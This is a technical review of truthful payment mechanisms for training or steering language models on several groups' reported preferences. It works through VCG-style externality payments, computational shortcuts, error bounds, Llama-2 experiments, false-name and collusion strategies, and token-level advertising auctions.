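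The reason is that truthfulness limits how much more a payment can charge for one report than for another. Suppose the payment is truthful and group 2 reports honestly. If group 1's true scores are (1, 0.5), claiming (1, 0) would raise its valuation by 0.062, so the payment must charge at least 0.062 more for reporting (1, 0) than for reporting (1, 0.5), or the group would gain by lying. If its true scores are (1, 0), claiming (1, 0.5) would lower its valuation by 0.124, so the extra charge for (1, 0) can be at most 0.124, or the group would again gain by lying.

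This range narrows if we add an intermediate report of (1, 0.25) and apply the same reasoning to each of the two steps. The total must then lie between 0.077 and 0.108. Each further halving of the steps halves the range again, because the gap between the limits for one step is the change in the group's size-weighted scores multiplied by the change in the model's probabilities. Halving a step halves both factors, so its gap falls to a quarter, while the number of steps only doubles. In the limit, the range shrinks to a single number, 0.093, which is the difference between the externality payments of 0.123 and 0.031.

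Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2009), in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general test. They treat the incentive constraints as a graph, and their test works for any set of outcomes, including an infinite one. Sun and colleagues use a special case. Each possible report is a point in the graph. The length of an arrow from one report to another is the valuation that a group of the second type gains by reporting honestly instead of posing as the first. The shortest route from one report to another sets an upper limit on the difference between their payments, and the shortest route back sets a lower limit. If the two lengths add up to zero, the limits coincide and the difference has only one possible value.

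The step-by-step argument needs a continuous training rule, meaning that small changes in the summed scores change the trained probabilities only slightly. Sun and colleagues prove that the rule is continuous for the KL divergence and for the chi-squared penalty, which adds up squared departures from the initial model. For chi-squared, they assume λ is large enough to keep every response's probability above zero, and then no probability can change by more than the largest change in the summed scores divided by λ. With a total variation penalty, the model in the two-response example with λ = 0.2 would keep the probability of A at one half until the gap between the summed scores reached 0.4, then jump to answering A every time. The theorem does not cover this rule, but it gives only a sufficient condition, so the truthful payments may be unique there too.

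### Whole-number group sizes

If everyone already knows the group sizes, the groups report only scores. Any set of allowed scores can then be changed gradually into any other, so the possible reports form a connected set. Sun and colleagues apply a theorem about connected sets from Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* to the case where every group has a known size of 1. They show that payment equivalence then holds for every training rule that some payment can make truthful, whether or not the rule is continuous.

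When group sizes are private, the set of possible reports is no longer connected. Sizes are whole numbers, so the reports fall into separate layers, one for each size. The argument from small steps links the payments within each layer but not between layers. It therefore doesn't rule out adding a fee of 0.1 for groups that claim two members while keeping the payment truthful.

Sun and colleagues close the gap with a uniform reward model, which gives every response the same score: 1 if the highest score has to be 1, or one divided by the number of responses if the scores have to sum to 1. A group that reports it adds the same amount to every response's summed score, so the trained model stays the same whatever size the group claims. Two reports that lead to the same model must cost the same, since a group would otherwise always make the cheaper one. The payment for reporting the uniform reward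 model must therefore be the same for every claimed group size.

The proof connects any two reports through the uniform scores. It keeps the size fixed while changing the first report's scores to the uniform ones in small steps. It then switches to the second report's size, which doesn't change the payment when the scores are uniform, and moves to the second report's scores in small steps. Each intermediate blend is also an allowed report. For instance, if the highest score has to be 1, the group's favourite response has a score of 1 in both the report and the uniform scores, so it keeps that score in every blend. These steps fix the difference between the payments for any two reports, whether or not their sizes match.

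The fee of 0.1 for two-member groups would therefore also have to apply to groups with uniform scores, and those groups would claim to have one member to avoid it.

### What the provider is still free to charge

If the training rule is continuous, every truthful payment is therefore the externality payment plus a fee that depends only on the other groups' reports and the initial model. Sun and colleagues' Theorem 4.11 concerns how large that fee can be.

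If the provider never wants to pay a group, the fee cannot be negative, whatever the other groups report. A group could always report uniform scores, which do not change the model and carry an externality payment of zero. It would then owe only the fee, so a negative fee would require the provider to pay the group. The externality payment, with a fee of zero, is therefore the lowest truthful payment under which the provider never pays a group.

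Individual rationality caps the fee. The provider has to set a group's fee without using that group's own report, so the fee must be low enough for whichever possible group benefits least from the mechanism. Sun and colleagues show how low this cap can be with an example that has two responses, the first of which the initial model almost never gives. The first group wants only that response, the other groups want only the second, and every group has size 1. Training then cannot make the first response more likely than it was initially. If its initial probability is 0.01, the first group's utility is at most 0.01, so the fee can't exceed 0.01.

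This upper limit binds only in cases like that one. Sun and colleagues conclude only that a payment with all the desired properties must come close to the externality payment "in some inputs". In the running example, given group 2's report, the group with the least to gain in group 1's place would have one member and true scores of (1, 0). It would value the trained model at 0.599 and pay 0.123, which leaves 0.476. The provider could therefore charge group 1 a fee of up to 0.476 on top of its payment of 0.031. With the maximum fee, group 1 would pay 0.506 in all and keep 0.231, and the mechanism would still be truthful and individually rational. The theorem therefore sets a firm lower limit on payments, but in many situations the upper limit is very high.

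The provider also has less freedom than an ordinary seller in setting the fee. It may charge hospitals different fees based on facts it can verify independently, but not based on anything they report. If it cannot check group sizes, it cannot add a charge per member, as software sellers often do, because groups would then have a reason to understate their size. It also cannot add a surcharge for groups with strong preferences. The externality payment already charges for influence, and any further charge that depends on the report would make some lie profitable.

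The analysis so far takes the training rule as given. Each affine maximiser has its own truthful payment, and a provider could choose different weights or a different κ to bring in more money. Sun and colleagues point to auction research on finding higher-revenue rules within this family. A provider that did the same would have to train a different model, which would usually be worse, and never better, by the original measure of regularised welfare.

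## Can the payment be computed for a real model, and how much do errors matter?

Computing a group's externality payment requires comparing the trained model with the model the other groups would have had without that group, so the provider must train an additional model for each group. With ten hospitals, it needs one training run to produce the shared model and ten more to calculate the payments. VCG payments generally require this kind of extra computation. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2010) puts the apparent increase at a factor of n + 1 for n participants.

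This is awkward because the groups share a model to save on training. The provider could have used the ten extra runs to train a private model for each hospital, and each hospital would have liked its private model at least as much as the shared one.

Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts for computing the payment. The exact payment uses N, the model with the highest regularised welfare for the other groups (O) among all possible models. Both shortcuts replace N with the best model from a smaller set. That model's O can't be higher than N's, so the resulting payment is never higher than the exact payment and is usually lower.

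### Choosing among saved checkpoints

Providers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. In the first shortcut, the provider calculates O for every checkpoint of the main run and uses the best one in place of N. This requires no extra training. The payment cannot be negative, because the final model is one of the checkpoints, so the best checkpoint is at least as good for the other groups as the final model.

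However, the group's own report affects the training run that produces the checkpoints, so the group has some influence over O(N). The proof of truthfulness relied on it having none. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is lost, but argue that the dependence is complex enough to make manipulation difficult in practice.

In the running example, manipulation is easy. Suppose training moves the probability of A steadily from 0.5 to its final value, and the provider saves the initial model and many checkpoints along the way. With honest reports, the probability falls to 0.475. Training on group 2's reports alone would have lowered it further, to 0.354, so the final model is the best checkpoint for group 2. Group 1 therefore pays nothing, instead of 0.031. If group 1 reports a score of 0.4 for B instead of 0.5, the summed scores tie and the probability stays at 0.5. Group 1 still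 pays nothing, and its valuation rises from 0.738 to 0.750. Any reported score between 0.4 and 0.5 also gets group 1 a better model for free, so it doesn't need to know group 2's scores exactly.

The larger lie of (1, 0) is still unprofitable. It raises the probability of A to 0.599, which makes the initial model the best checkpoint for group 2. Group 1 then pays 0.079 and keeps 0.721, less than it would keep by being honest. A real training run involves far more responses and a less direct path, so profitable lies may be harder to find there.

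### Stopping the extra runs early

In the second shortcut, the provider starts a training run without the group but stops it early. The group does not influence this run, so the proof of truthfulness still works with the unfinished model in place of N. The provider must also choose the stopping point without using the group's report.

The payment can now be negative, because the final shared model may be better for the other groups than a model whose training stopped early. If the provider stops group 2's solo run when the probability of A reaches 0.49, O is 0.706, compared with 0.714 for the honest joint model, so the provider would owe 0.008 to group 1. If the provider lets the run continue until the probability reaches 0.40, group 1 pays 0.026, which is close to the exact payment.

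In effect, early stopping gives the group a discount on the exact payment, equal to O(N) minus O for the unfinished model. A group that reports uniform scores has an exact payment of zero, so it would be paid the whole discount. Rounding negative payments up to zero would bring back the incentive to lie. With the run stopped at 0.49, group 1 would pay nothing whether it reported honestly or reported 0.45 for B, and the false report would raise its valuation to 0.744. A flat fee to cover the discount would keep the mechanism truthful, but too high a fee could leave some groups with negative utility.

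Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between theoretical guarantees and computational efficiency. They leave open whether any efficient method could be truthful and individually rational, with payments that are never negative.

### When training misses the best model

The shared model is also imperfect, because a real training run will usually fall short of the maximum that the proof of truthfulness assumes. According to *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009), combining VCG payments with an arbitrary approximation algorithm does not generally produce a truthful mechanism.

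The gain from lying is still limited if the group cannot influence the comparison model and training always comes within δ of the maximum. Since the group's utility moves one for one with true regularised welfare, honesty then gives it at most δ less than the best it could get, so no lie can gain more than δ. But δ is a shortfall in the combined welfare of all the groups, so in a run for a hundred groups it could exceed one small group's entire stake.

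The provider can avoid this problem by choosing from a fixed menu of models. It trains the candidates in advance, calculates the regularised welfare of each from the reports, and picks the best. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) calls a rule like this "maximal in its range" and proves that VCG payments make it truthful. It also shows that, in auctions where bidders want bundles of items, such rules are nearly the only ones that VCG payments make truthful. To leave out a group, the provider only has to rank the same candidates again without that group's reports.

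The guarantee requires the provider to fix the menu without knowing the participants' valuations. *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) states this condition explicitly, and the checkpoint shortcut violates it. A larger menu can contain a better model but takes more resources to prepare and evaluate.

### Faster payments in other settings

*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* shows that a mechanism can calculate payments from a single run if each participant reports only a single number and the mechanism may randomise. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) extends the idea to VCG prices for rules that pick the best lottery over outcomes from a fixed range. These mechanisms are truthful in expectation, meaning that honesty is best on average over the mechanism's random choices. This guarantee may suit an advertiser who enters thousands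 of auctions better than a hospital that signs one contract.

More recent work speeds up payment calculations by using the structure of a particular problem. In *Inference Auctions* (2026), users bid on the order in which a platform processes their requests to a language model. Removing one user's bids only reorders requests locally, so the platform can calculate the effects from stored totals instead of recomputing the whole schedule. Training has no comparable shortcut because one group's reward model can influence every weight in the network.

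*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the results of its main search when it looks for the best outcome without each advertiser. This cut the extra computation by at least 99% compared with starting each of these searches from scratch. A provider could try something similar by starting each leave-one-out run from the finished shared model. But the omitted group's report shaped that model, so the group could again influence its own bill unless the run reached the true optimum.

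*Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) describes an auction for generated banner images that uses approximate VCG-style prices, which do not guarantee truthfulness. In its experiments, bidders had less incentive to lie when the mechanism drew more random samples to choose the image. Auctions for single replies can also compute payments from sampled responses without retraining, but a group that commissions a trained model still has to pay for training.

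### How much wrong scores matter

Even with perfect training, the provider may work with scores that differ from what the groups reported. Sun and colleagues prove that if the score the mechanism uses is within ε of the reported score for every group and every possible response, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε, on average, by misreporting its reward model. For a group of five and an error of 0.02, this limit is 2 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.2. No model can be worth more than 5 to that group, so the gain is at most 4% of its highest possible valuation. Sun and colleagues expect groups to be honest when finding and preparing the best lie would cost more than the limit.

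The proof starts from the fact that changing every score by at most ε changes the average score by at most ε. The group's size-weighted valuation of any model therefore changes by at most wε. As before, write V for the group's true size-weighted valuation, and write V̂ for the version based on the wrong scores. Let M* be the model that maximises V + O, and M̂ the model that the provider picks by maximising V̂ + O. Then

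V(M̂) + O(M̂) ≥ V̂(M̂) + O(M̂) − wε ≥ V̂(M*) + O(M*) − wε ≥ V(M*) + O(M*) − 2wε.

Each outer step replaces one version of the valuation with the other and loses at most wε. The middle step holds because M̂ is the provider's best model under the wrong scores. No report can give the group more than M* would, so a lie gains at most 2wε. Sun and colleagues state the theorem for lies about scores, but the same argument covers lies about size.

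Errors in the other groups' scores do not appear in this limit, because they affect O in the same way whether or not the group is honest. They can still make the model worse. Regularised welfare may fall by up to 2ε times the total number of members, which is 0.4 for two groups of five that both have an error of 0.02.

The limit is often much larger than the actual loss. In the running example, an error of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.04. The most harmful error of that size makes A's score 0.02 too low and B's 0.02 too high, but group 1 loses only 0.0002 because the welfare curve is flat at its peak. With a fixed menu, the loss can come much closer to the limit, since a small error may switch the choice from one model to a very different one.

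The theorem is also hard to apply to learned reward models, because ε has to cover every possible response. A reward model may be accurate on ordinary text but very wrong on an unusual response, and its largest error then sets ε. Once ε reaches 0.5, the limit equals w, the group's highest possible valuation, so it no longer rules anything out.

The proof needs less than this. It uses only the average errors over the responses that M̂ and M* produce, so a large error on a response that neither model gives does no harm. But training raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates, so M̂ is likely to produce responses where the errors are large. The usual accuracy measure is also an unreliable guide to ε, because Wu found that it can miss heavy label corruption.

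Sampling errors in the valuations, which Sun and colleagues give as one source of noise, are easier to control. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the mean score of 1,000 independent responses has a standard error of at most 0.016, and a larger sample reduces it.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) derives the error from the learning process instead of assuming a value for it. The mechanism learns each participant's costs from feedback, picks the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost, and charges VCG payments. The most a participant can gain by lying then depends on the learning error. The paper covers general allocation problems, so a provider would still need a comparable error bound for reward models that score text.

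### The experiments with Llama-2

Sun and colleagues tried the mechanism on Llama-2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. In one game, the model acted as an assistant, and one group wanted harmless replies while the other wanted humorous ones. In the other game, it summarised Reddit posts, and the groups cared about the quality of the summary and its faithfulness to the original. There were no human participants, and each group was represented by a reward model and an invented size. The two groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

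The mechanism in the experiments chose from a fixed set of hybrid models, using the KL divergence as its penalty. The hybrids were made by training one model on each reward alone and then mixing the two models' weights, a technique called Rewarded Soups.

Group 1 tried two kinds of lie. It could multiply its reported size by a factor α, which required no knowledge of the other group. It could also report β times its own reward plus (1 − β) times the other group's. Setting β = 1 gives an honest report, and β = 2 gives twice its own reward minus the other group's.

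Both lies raised group 1's valuation and also raised the payments. In every game, honesty gave the highest utility. Sun and colleagues plot these results as curves, but they give numbers for further simulations with three groups, which value helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. The next table shows what happens to group 1, which values helpfulness, when it misstates its size in two of these simulations. The payment is its valuation minus its utility.

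| Claimed size ÷ true size | Sizes 3, 2, 1: valuation | Payment | Utility | Sizes 4, 5, 3: valuation | Payment | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 (honest) | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 |
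| 3 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 |

In the second game, group 1 changes nothing by claiming 1.5 times its true size, because the same candidate still wins. If it claims three times its true size, it gets its ideal model but pays more than that model is worth to it.

The second kind of lie also raises the group's valuation but lowers its utility. With sizes of 3, 1 and 4, an honest group 1 has a valuation of 0.79 and pays nothing, since the other groups would have chosen the same model without it. When it lies with β = 2, its valuation rises to 2.66 and its utility falls to −1.04.

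No group could have gained by lying in any of these games. The proof of truthfulness applies in full when the mechanism chooses exactly from a fixed menu and uses the same measured valuations throughout, as it does here, so this result would hold with any base model. In the first game in the table, group 1's utility is total welfare minus about 2.5 in every row, as the proof requires. The experiments do show that simple lies can change the outcome a great deal. In the second game, tripling the claimed size cuts total welfare from 6.94 to 4.00.

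The three-group figures also add up as though the penalty for departing from the initial model were zero or negligible, so they appear to test ordinary VCG payments more than the extension needed for regularised welfare.

Errors could easily matter at this scale. In the first game, group 1 loses only 0.07 of utility by overstating its size, while the noise theorem's upper bound on the gain from lying is 0.12 for a group of three if scores are off by 0.02. A real provider would also have to decide how to build the menu of candidates. In the experiments, lies changed only which candidate won. If a provider trained its candidates on the groups' reported reward models, the reports would also affect the menu, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The provider could avoid this by building the menu from its own standard reward models, but it might then miss what a particular group wants.

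No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026. Sun and colleagues did not test either of their shortcuts on Llama-2, so no one has measured how much checkpoints or early stopping would distort the payments for a real training run.

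## What can groups still gain by splitting up or colluding?

The proof of truthfulness compares a group's honest report with any other report it could make, while the list of groups and everyone else's reports stay fixed. It therefore does not cover a group that registers under two names, which changes the list, or two groups that agree on what to report, which changes two reports at once. Sun and colleagues do not analyse either tactic, and their experiments test only lies by a single group. Economists have known for more than twenty years that both tactics can defeat VCG payments in auctions.

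### False names and collusion in auctions

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies bidders who submit extra bids under invented identities, such as a second email address. In its example, an auctioneer sells two goods, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the other bidders get. Bidder 1 values each good at 7 and the pair at 14, while bidder 2 wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under one name, bidder 1 wins both goods and pays 12, the value that bidder 2 loses. If bidder 1 instead bids 7 for a different good under each of two names, both names win. Each name then reduces the others' total value from 12 to 7, so each pays 5, and bidder 1 pays 10 in total.

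Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction rule for several goods can both resist false names and always choose the most valuable allocation. To see why, suppose such a rule exists, and that two bidders each value a different good at 7 while a third values the pair at 12. Each of the two could still win with a bid just above 5, so the rule cannot charge either of them much more than 5. A single bidder who wants both goods could pose as those two, so the rule cannot charge that bidder much more than 10 for the pair. If that bidder actually values each good at 5.5, the rival who values the pair at 12 should win, since the bidder's total is only 11. But by claiming to value each good at 7, the bidder gets the pair for about 10 and gains about 1.

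Colluding bidders can even win without paying anything. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example in which one bidder will pay $2 billion for two radio licences together, and two others will each pay $0.5 billion for a single licence. The two small bidders should lose. If they both bid $2 billion, each wins a licence at a price of zero because, given the other's inflated bid, neither appears to impose a loss on anyone else. One bidder using two names can do the same.

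Ausubel and Milgrom trace these problems to bidders who want goods only in combination. If every bidder treats the goods as substitutes, bidders can't profit from using false names, and losing bidders can't profit from colluding. Yokoo and colleagues give a related condition that is easier to apply to a shared model. They show that false names are unprofitable if each new bidder always adds less to the highest achievable total value when more bidders are already present.

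### Splitting a group in two

Groups that share a language model violate that condition whenever they want the same thing. The running example shows this using Sun and colleagues' payment formula (the figures are not from their paper). Suppose group 1 has two members, both with true scores of (1, 0.5), and faces the usual group 2. The trained probability of A is 0.599, and group 1's size-weighted valuation is 1.599. If group 1 registers as one group of size 2, it pays 0.123. If its members register as two groups of size 1 with the same honest scores, they get the same model and each pays 0.031. Their total payment is 0.061, about half as much.

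When a group splits in two, each half pays only for the difference its report makes once the other half's report is counted. Each half moves the model about half as far as the whole group would, which under the KL penalty costs about a quarter as much, so the two halves together pay about half of what the whole group would have paid.

The saving can also occur with other numbers. Under the externality payment, an honest group's utility is how much its presence raises the highest achievable regularised welfare. That maximum is 0.744 without group 1, 1.451 with one of its members and 2.220 with both, so the first member adds 0.707 and the second adds 0.769. If the group registers as a whole, its utility is the sum of these amounts, 1.476. If the members register separately, each counts as the second to join and gets a utility of 0.769, for a total of 1.537.

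Each new member of a like-minded group adds at least as much to the maximum regularised welfare as the one before. For any fixed model, regularised welfare rises in a straight line as the group grows, with a slope equal to the group's valuation of that model. The provider picks the model with the highest line, and the slope of the highest line never falls as the group grows. Honest splitting therefore never raises a group's bill, whatever the penalty. With the KL penalty, it always lowers the bill unless the group scores every response the same.

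Large groups save the most by splitting up. If group 1 had ten members, it would pay 0.965 as one group, 0.194 as two groups of five and 0.018 as ten groups of one. Each group of one pays little because it has little effect on the model.

If a group splits and its parts report honestly, only the provider loses money, because the model and group 2's payment stay the same. The split may not involve deceit. A hospital chain could register each of its sites as a separate group, and the definition of a group doesn't specify whether two like-minded hospitals are one group of two or two groups of one. Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same distortion in auctions, where two bidders who would pay nothing separately may face a price of $2 billion if they merge first.

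Inventing members is a worse problem, because a group doesn't lose money when it registers the invented members as separate groups. It does lose money if it overstates its size under one name, as the payment table showed. The next table gives the outcomes for a group with one real member that reports (1, 0.5) under each of its names.

| Names used | Trained probability of A | True valuation | Total payment | Utility |
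| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (honest) | 0.475 | 0.738 | 0.031 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.799 | 0.061 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.870 | 0.935 | 0.080 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.018 | 0.976 |

With ten names, group 1 gets almost exactly the model it wants and pays less than it would have paid for honest influence. Group 2's valuation drops from 0.715 to 0.407. If group 2 retaliated with ten names of its own, both groups would pay heavily to cancel each other out. Group 1's utility would be 0.408 and group 2's 0.455, compared with 0.707 and 0.670 if both had used one name.

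### Two groups that agree to exaggerate

Suppose the two members really are separate groups, each of size 1 with true scores of (1, 0.5). If everyone reports honestly, each has a utility of 0.769. If both report (1, 0), the probability of A rises from 0.599 to 0.802. Each then values the new model at 0.901 and pays 0.095 instead of 0.031, so its utility rises to 0.806. Group 2's valuation falls from 0.641 to 0.519, and true regularised welfare falls from 2.220 to 2.125.

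Either group would lose by exaggerating alone. The table shows the utilities of the two like-minded groups, with the row group's first.

| | Partner honest | Partner reports (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.769, 0.769 | 0.828, 0.741 |
| Reports (1, 0) | 0.741, 0.828 | 0.806, 0.806 |

A group that makes a false report loses between 0.02 and 0.03, while its partner gains about 0.06 because the model moves closer to the partner's wishes without the partner paying for the shift. Under the agreement, each group lies to benefit the other.

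Truthfulness offers some protection against collusion. Honest reporting is each group's best reply to anything its partner does, so each has a reason to break the agreement. A group that returns to honest reporting raises its utility from 0.806 to 0.828 and leaves its partner with 0.741, less than the partner would have had without a deal. The two groups therefore need a way to enforce the agreement, such as a contract or a chance to see each other's reports.

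Collusion is easier in the single-item Vickrey auction. Marshall and Marx (2006) find in *Bidder collusion* that a cartel can eliminate competition among its members at second-price auctions even when it cannot control their bids. A member who has promised to stand aside can win only by outbidding a colleague who values the item more, and would then pay more than their own value for the item.

Groups with a common owner don't need such discipline. If the two-member group from the splitting example registers as two groups and has both report (1, 0), its total utility is 1.613, compared with 1.537 if it splits and reports honestly, and 1.476 if it registers as one group and reports honestly.

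### Checking identities

A provider can counter false names by checking identities. If it sells to hospitals, for example, it can ask for a licence number and treat all sites with the same owner as one group. This removes the gain from splitting, though the provider still has to decide what counts as common ownership. Identity checks do not stop independent hospitals from colluding. Yokoo and colleagues show that an auction can resist false names without resisting collusion, and vice versa. For instance, if an auctioneer sets a fixed price and picks the winner at random from everyone willing to pay it, bidders cannot gain by colluding, but one bidder can improve its chances by entering several times.

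Automated annotators make the checks harder, because a group's size means little if its members are copies of the same program. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that operators can duplicate AI agents at almost no cost, and that methods for proving that an account belongs to a unique human do not apply to them. It suggests identifying agents by model fingerprints, statements from their operators or money deposits, but describes the problem as open.

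Existing agent networks suggest that a count of names can be a poor measure of how many separate participants there are. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ratings under ERC-8004, a public standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. On the Base blockchain, it flagged 92.6% of the ratings that had a claimed proof of payment as the work of false identities. It flagged the same share of ratings with no evidence of any interaction, so self-declared proof did not help separate real customers from fake ones.

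A provider could instead limit influence by something harder to copy than a name. For payments between agents, *AgentValve* (2026) caps an attacker's total take by the capacity of the links between the attacker's identities and the rest of the network, so adding identities on the attacker's side does not raise the cap. A training provider might similarly tie a group's total weight to its verified patients or staff, regardless of how many annotators it runs.

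### Charging blocs

If a provider knows from ownership records that two groups act together, it can charge them jointly for their combined effect on everyone else. In the running example, the joint charge would be 0.123, the same as for a single group of size 2, and the pair would again do best by reporting honestly.

Inferring the bloc from similar reports is riskier. The charge would then depend on what each group reports, so a group could avoid it by altering its scores slightly. The externality payment does little to deter such small lies. Independent hospitals that happen to agree would also pay more.

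A defence against collusion can end up favouring the colluders, as a test with hospital data shows. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) simulates honest hospitals that jointly train a predictive model by sending in updates, while false participants try to ruin it. One defence gives less weight to participants whose updates look alike. It worked perfectly against identical false participants, even when they made up 60% of the total. But when each false participant added its own random noise, their updates looked less alike than those of the honest hospitals, which reflected similar patients. With five false participants, the defence gradually shifted all the weight to them.

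*Fortytwo* (2025) proposes a comparable discount for a network in which language models rank one another's answers. If one model ranks another in the top half much more often than chance would predict, the first model's support for the second counts for less. This baseline assumes random rankings, so a model that gives better answers could also trigger the discount. Language models can also disguise a bloc. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single model that runs several sellers in a marketplace and words each seller's fraudulent listings differently.

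### Rules that resist false names

The remaining option is to change the rule so that extra names bring no advantage. An auctioneer can do this by always selling all the goods as one bundle, but then the goods are never divided between bidders who want different things. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000), in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, offer a rule that can divide the goods and still resists false names. It does not guarantee the most valuable allocation, but in their simulations it achieved more total value than selling a single bundle.

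No payment for the training rule in the running example is truthful, individually rational, never negative and proof against splitting. Every truthful payment is the externality payment plus a fee that the provider sets without using the group's own report. Splitting the ten-member group into two fives saves 0.771, so the two halves' fees would have to total at least that much to deter the split. But neither fee can exceed the utility of any other group that might take that half's place. One such group is a single member with scores of (0, 1), whose utility there would be only 0.202, so the two fees can total at most 0.404. The provider could make up the difference only by paying groups that register under one name, including groups that don't care about the outcome. A provider that insists on all four properties has to train a different model, with lower regularised welfare in at least some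 cases.

Research on shared goods may be a better starting point than research on auctions of separate items. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) considers a good that many people can use at once but that the provider can withhold from those who do not pay. It shows that VCG is vulnerable to false names here too, and so is the Shapley mechanism, which divides a fixed cost equally among everyone willing to pay an equal share.

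False names do not always cause harm in that setting. Suppose the good costs 1 and two people value it at 0.7 and 0.4. The second person will not pay an equal share of 0.5, and the first will not pay the full cost alone, so nobody gets the good. If the first person adds a false name, the cost is split three ways. The first person then pays two thirds and the second pays one third, which is less than the good is worth to each of them. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) proves a more general result, that false names leave the Shapley mechanism's worst-case welfare unchanged. However, this mechanism decides only whether to fund a good and who may use it, while groups that share a language model also disagree about what the good should be.

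None of these remedies appears to have been tested with payments for training a language model on several groups' preferences. The hospital study comes closest because it tests both an identity check and a similarity discount during training. However, its false participants want to wreck the model, and nobody in the study pays for influence.

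## How do auctions work when the price is set for each output?

An auction for a single output sets new prices each time a language model answers a prompt, without any training run. Participants bid to influence the answer. Nearly all the papers on these auctions are motivated by advertising. For instance, if a user asks about a holiday in Hawaii, an airline and a hotel might both want the reply to mention them. The provider has seconds to produce the reply and calculate what each advertiser owes.

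The designs differ in what an advertiser reports, which can be a whole language model, scores for possible replies, or a single number. This matters for incentives as much as the payment rule does, because an advertiser can lie only about what it reports.

### Bidding for the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction held at each of these steps. Each advertiser has its own language model, which the provider can query, and submits one number as its bid. The provider combines the models' next-token distributions, weighted by the bids, draws a token from the combined distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

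Suppose the next token is either "flight" or "resort". The airline bids 2, and its model gives "flight" a probability of 0.8. The hotel bids 1, and its model gives "flight" a probability of 0.3. The provider draws "flight" with the bid-weighted average probability, (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.633.

An advertiser's language model shows which distribution the advertiser would like best, but not how much the advertiser values any other distribution. Dütting and colleagues therefore assume very little about preferences. They assume that an advertiser prefers one distribution to another if, for every token, the first distribution's probability is on the same side of the advertiser's ideal probability as the second's and at least as close to it. For example, an advertiser whose ideal probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2). The assumption doesn't rank (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8,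 0.2), because the first token's probability is below the ideal in one and above it in the other.

The paper then sets two requirements for the auction. First, one bid should cost at least as much as another if and only if it produces a distribution that the advertiser likes at least as well. Second, if one bid gives the advertiser a better result than another against some set of rival bids, it should never give a worse result against a different set. Payments are numbers and can always be put in order, so the first requirement means that an advertiser can rank all the distributions its bids could produce. The second keeps that ranking consistent whatever the rivals bid. The designer can then relabel the bids in order of their results, so that a higher bid never gives the advertiser a worse distribution. A combining rule with this property is called monotone. Designers who accept both requirements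 can therefore restrict themselves to monotone rules.

The bid-weighted average is monotone. As the airline's bid rises from zero, the probability of "flight" increases from 0.3 towards 0.8 but never exceeds 0.8.

### Second-price payments for tokens

The winner of a Vickrey auction pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A token auction has no single winner, because a higher bid only shifts the probabilities of the tokens, but a similar payment rule works if the random draw is fixed in advance. For example, the provider draws a number r between 0 and 1 and writes "flight" if r is below that token's probability.

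If r is 0.2, "flight" would appear even if the airline bid nothing, so the airline pays nothing. If r is 0.5, "flight" appears only if the airline bids at least 0.67, and the airline pays that amount instead of its bid of 2. If r is 0.7, the provider writes "resort" and the airline again pays nothing. Averaged over all values of r, the airline pays 0.216 for this token. The hotel's average payment, calculated the same way, is 0.072.

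Dütting and colleagues prove that a draw with such thresholds exists for any number of tokens, provided the rule is monotone. The expected payment does not depend on which such draw the provider uses. It is

payment = ∫ (D(b′) − D(b)) db′, taken from 0 to the actual bid b,

where D(b) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the distribution the advertiser wants and the one its bid of b produces. (The paper prints the two distances the other way round, which would make every payment negative.) If the airline's benefit grows in proportion to the fall in D, its best bid is its true value for one unit of closeness. For other preferences the rule promises less: a better distribution costs more.

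### Combining rules from training losses

Suppose each advertiser's model came from ordinary training on the advertiser's own texts. Dütting and colleagues show that training a single model on all the texts, weighted by the bids, would ideally produce the bid-weighted average.

They also consider advertisers who each apply RLHF to the same starting model, but with different reward functions. RLHF on the bid-weighted average of the rewards would then produce a log-linear rule, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result. In the example, this rule gives "flight" a probability of 0.655.

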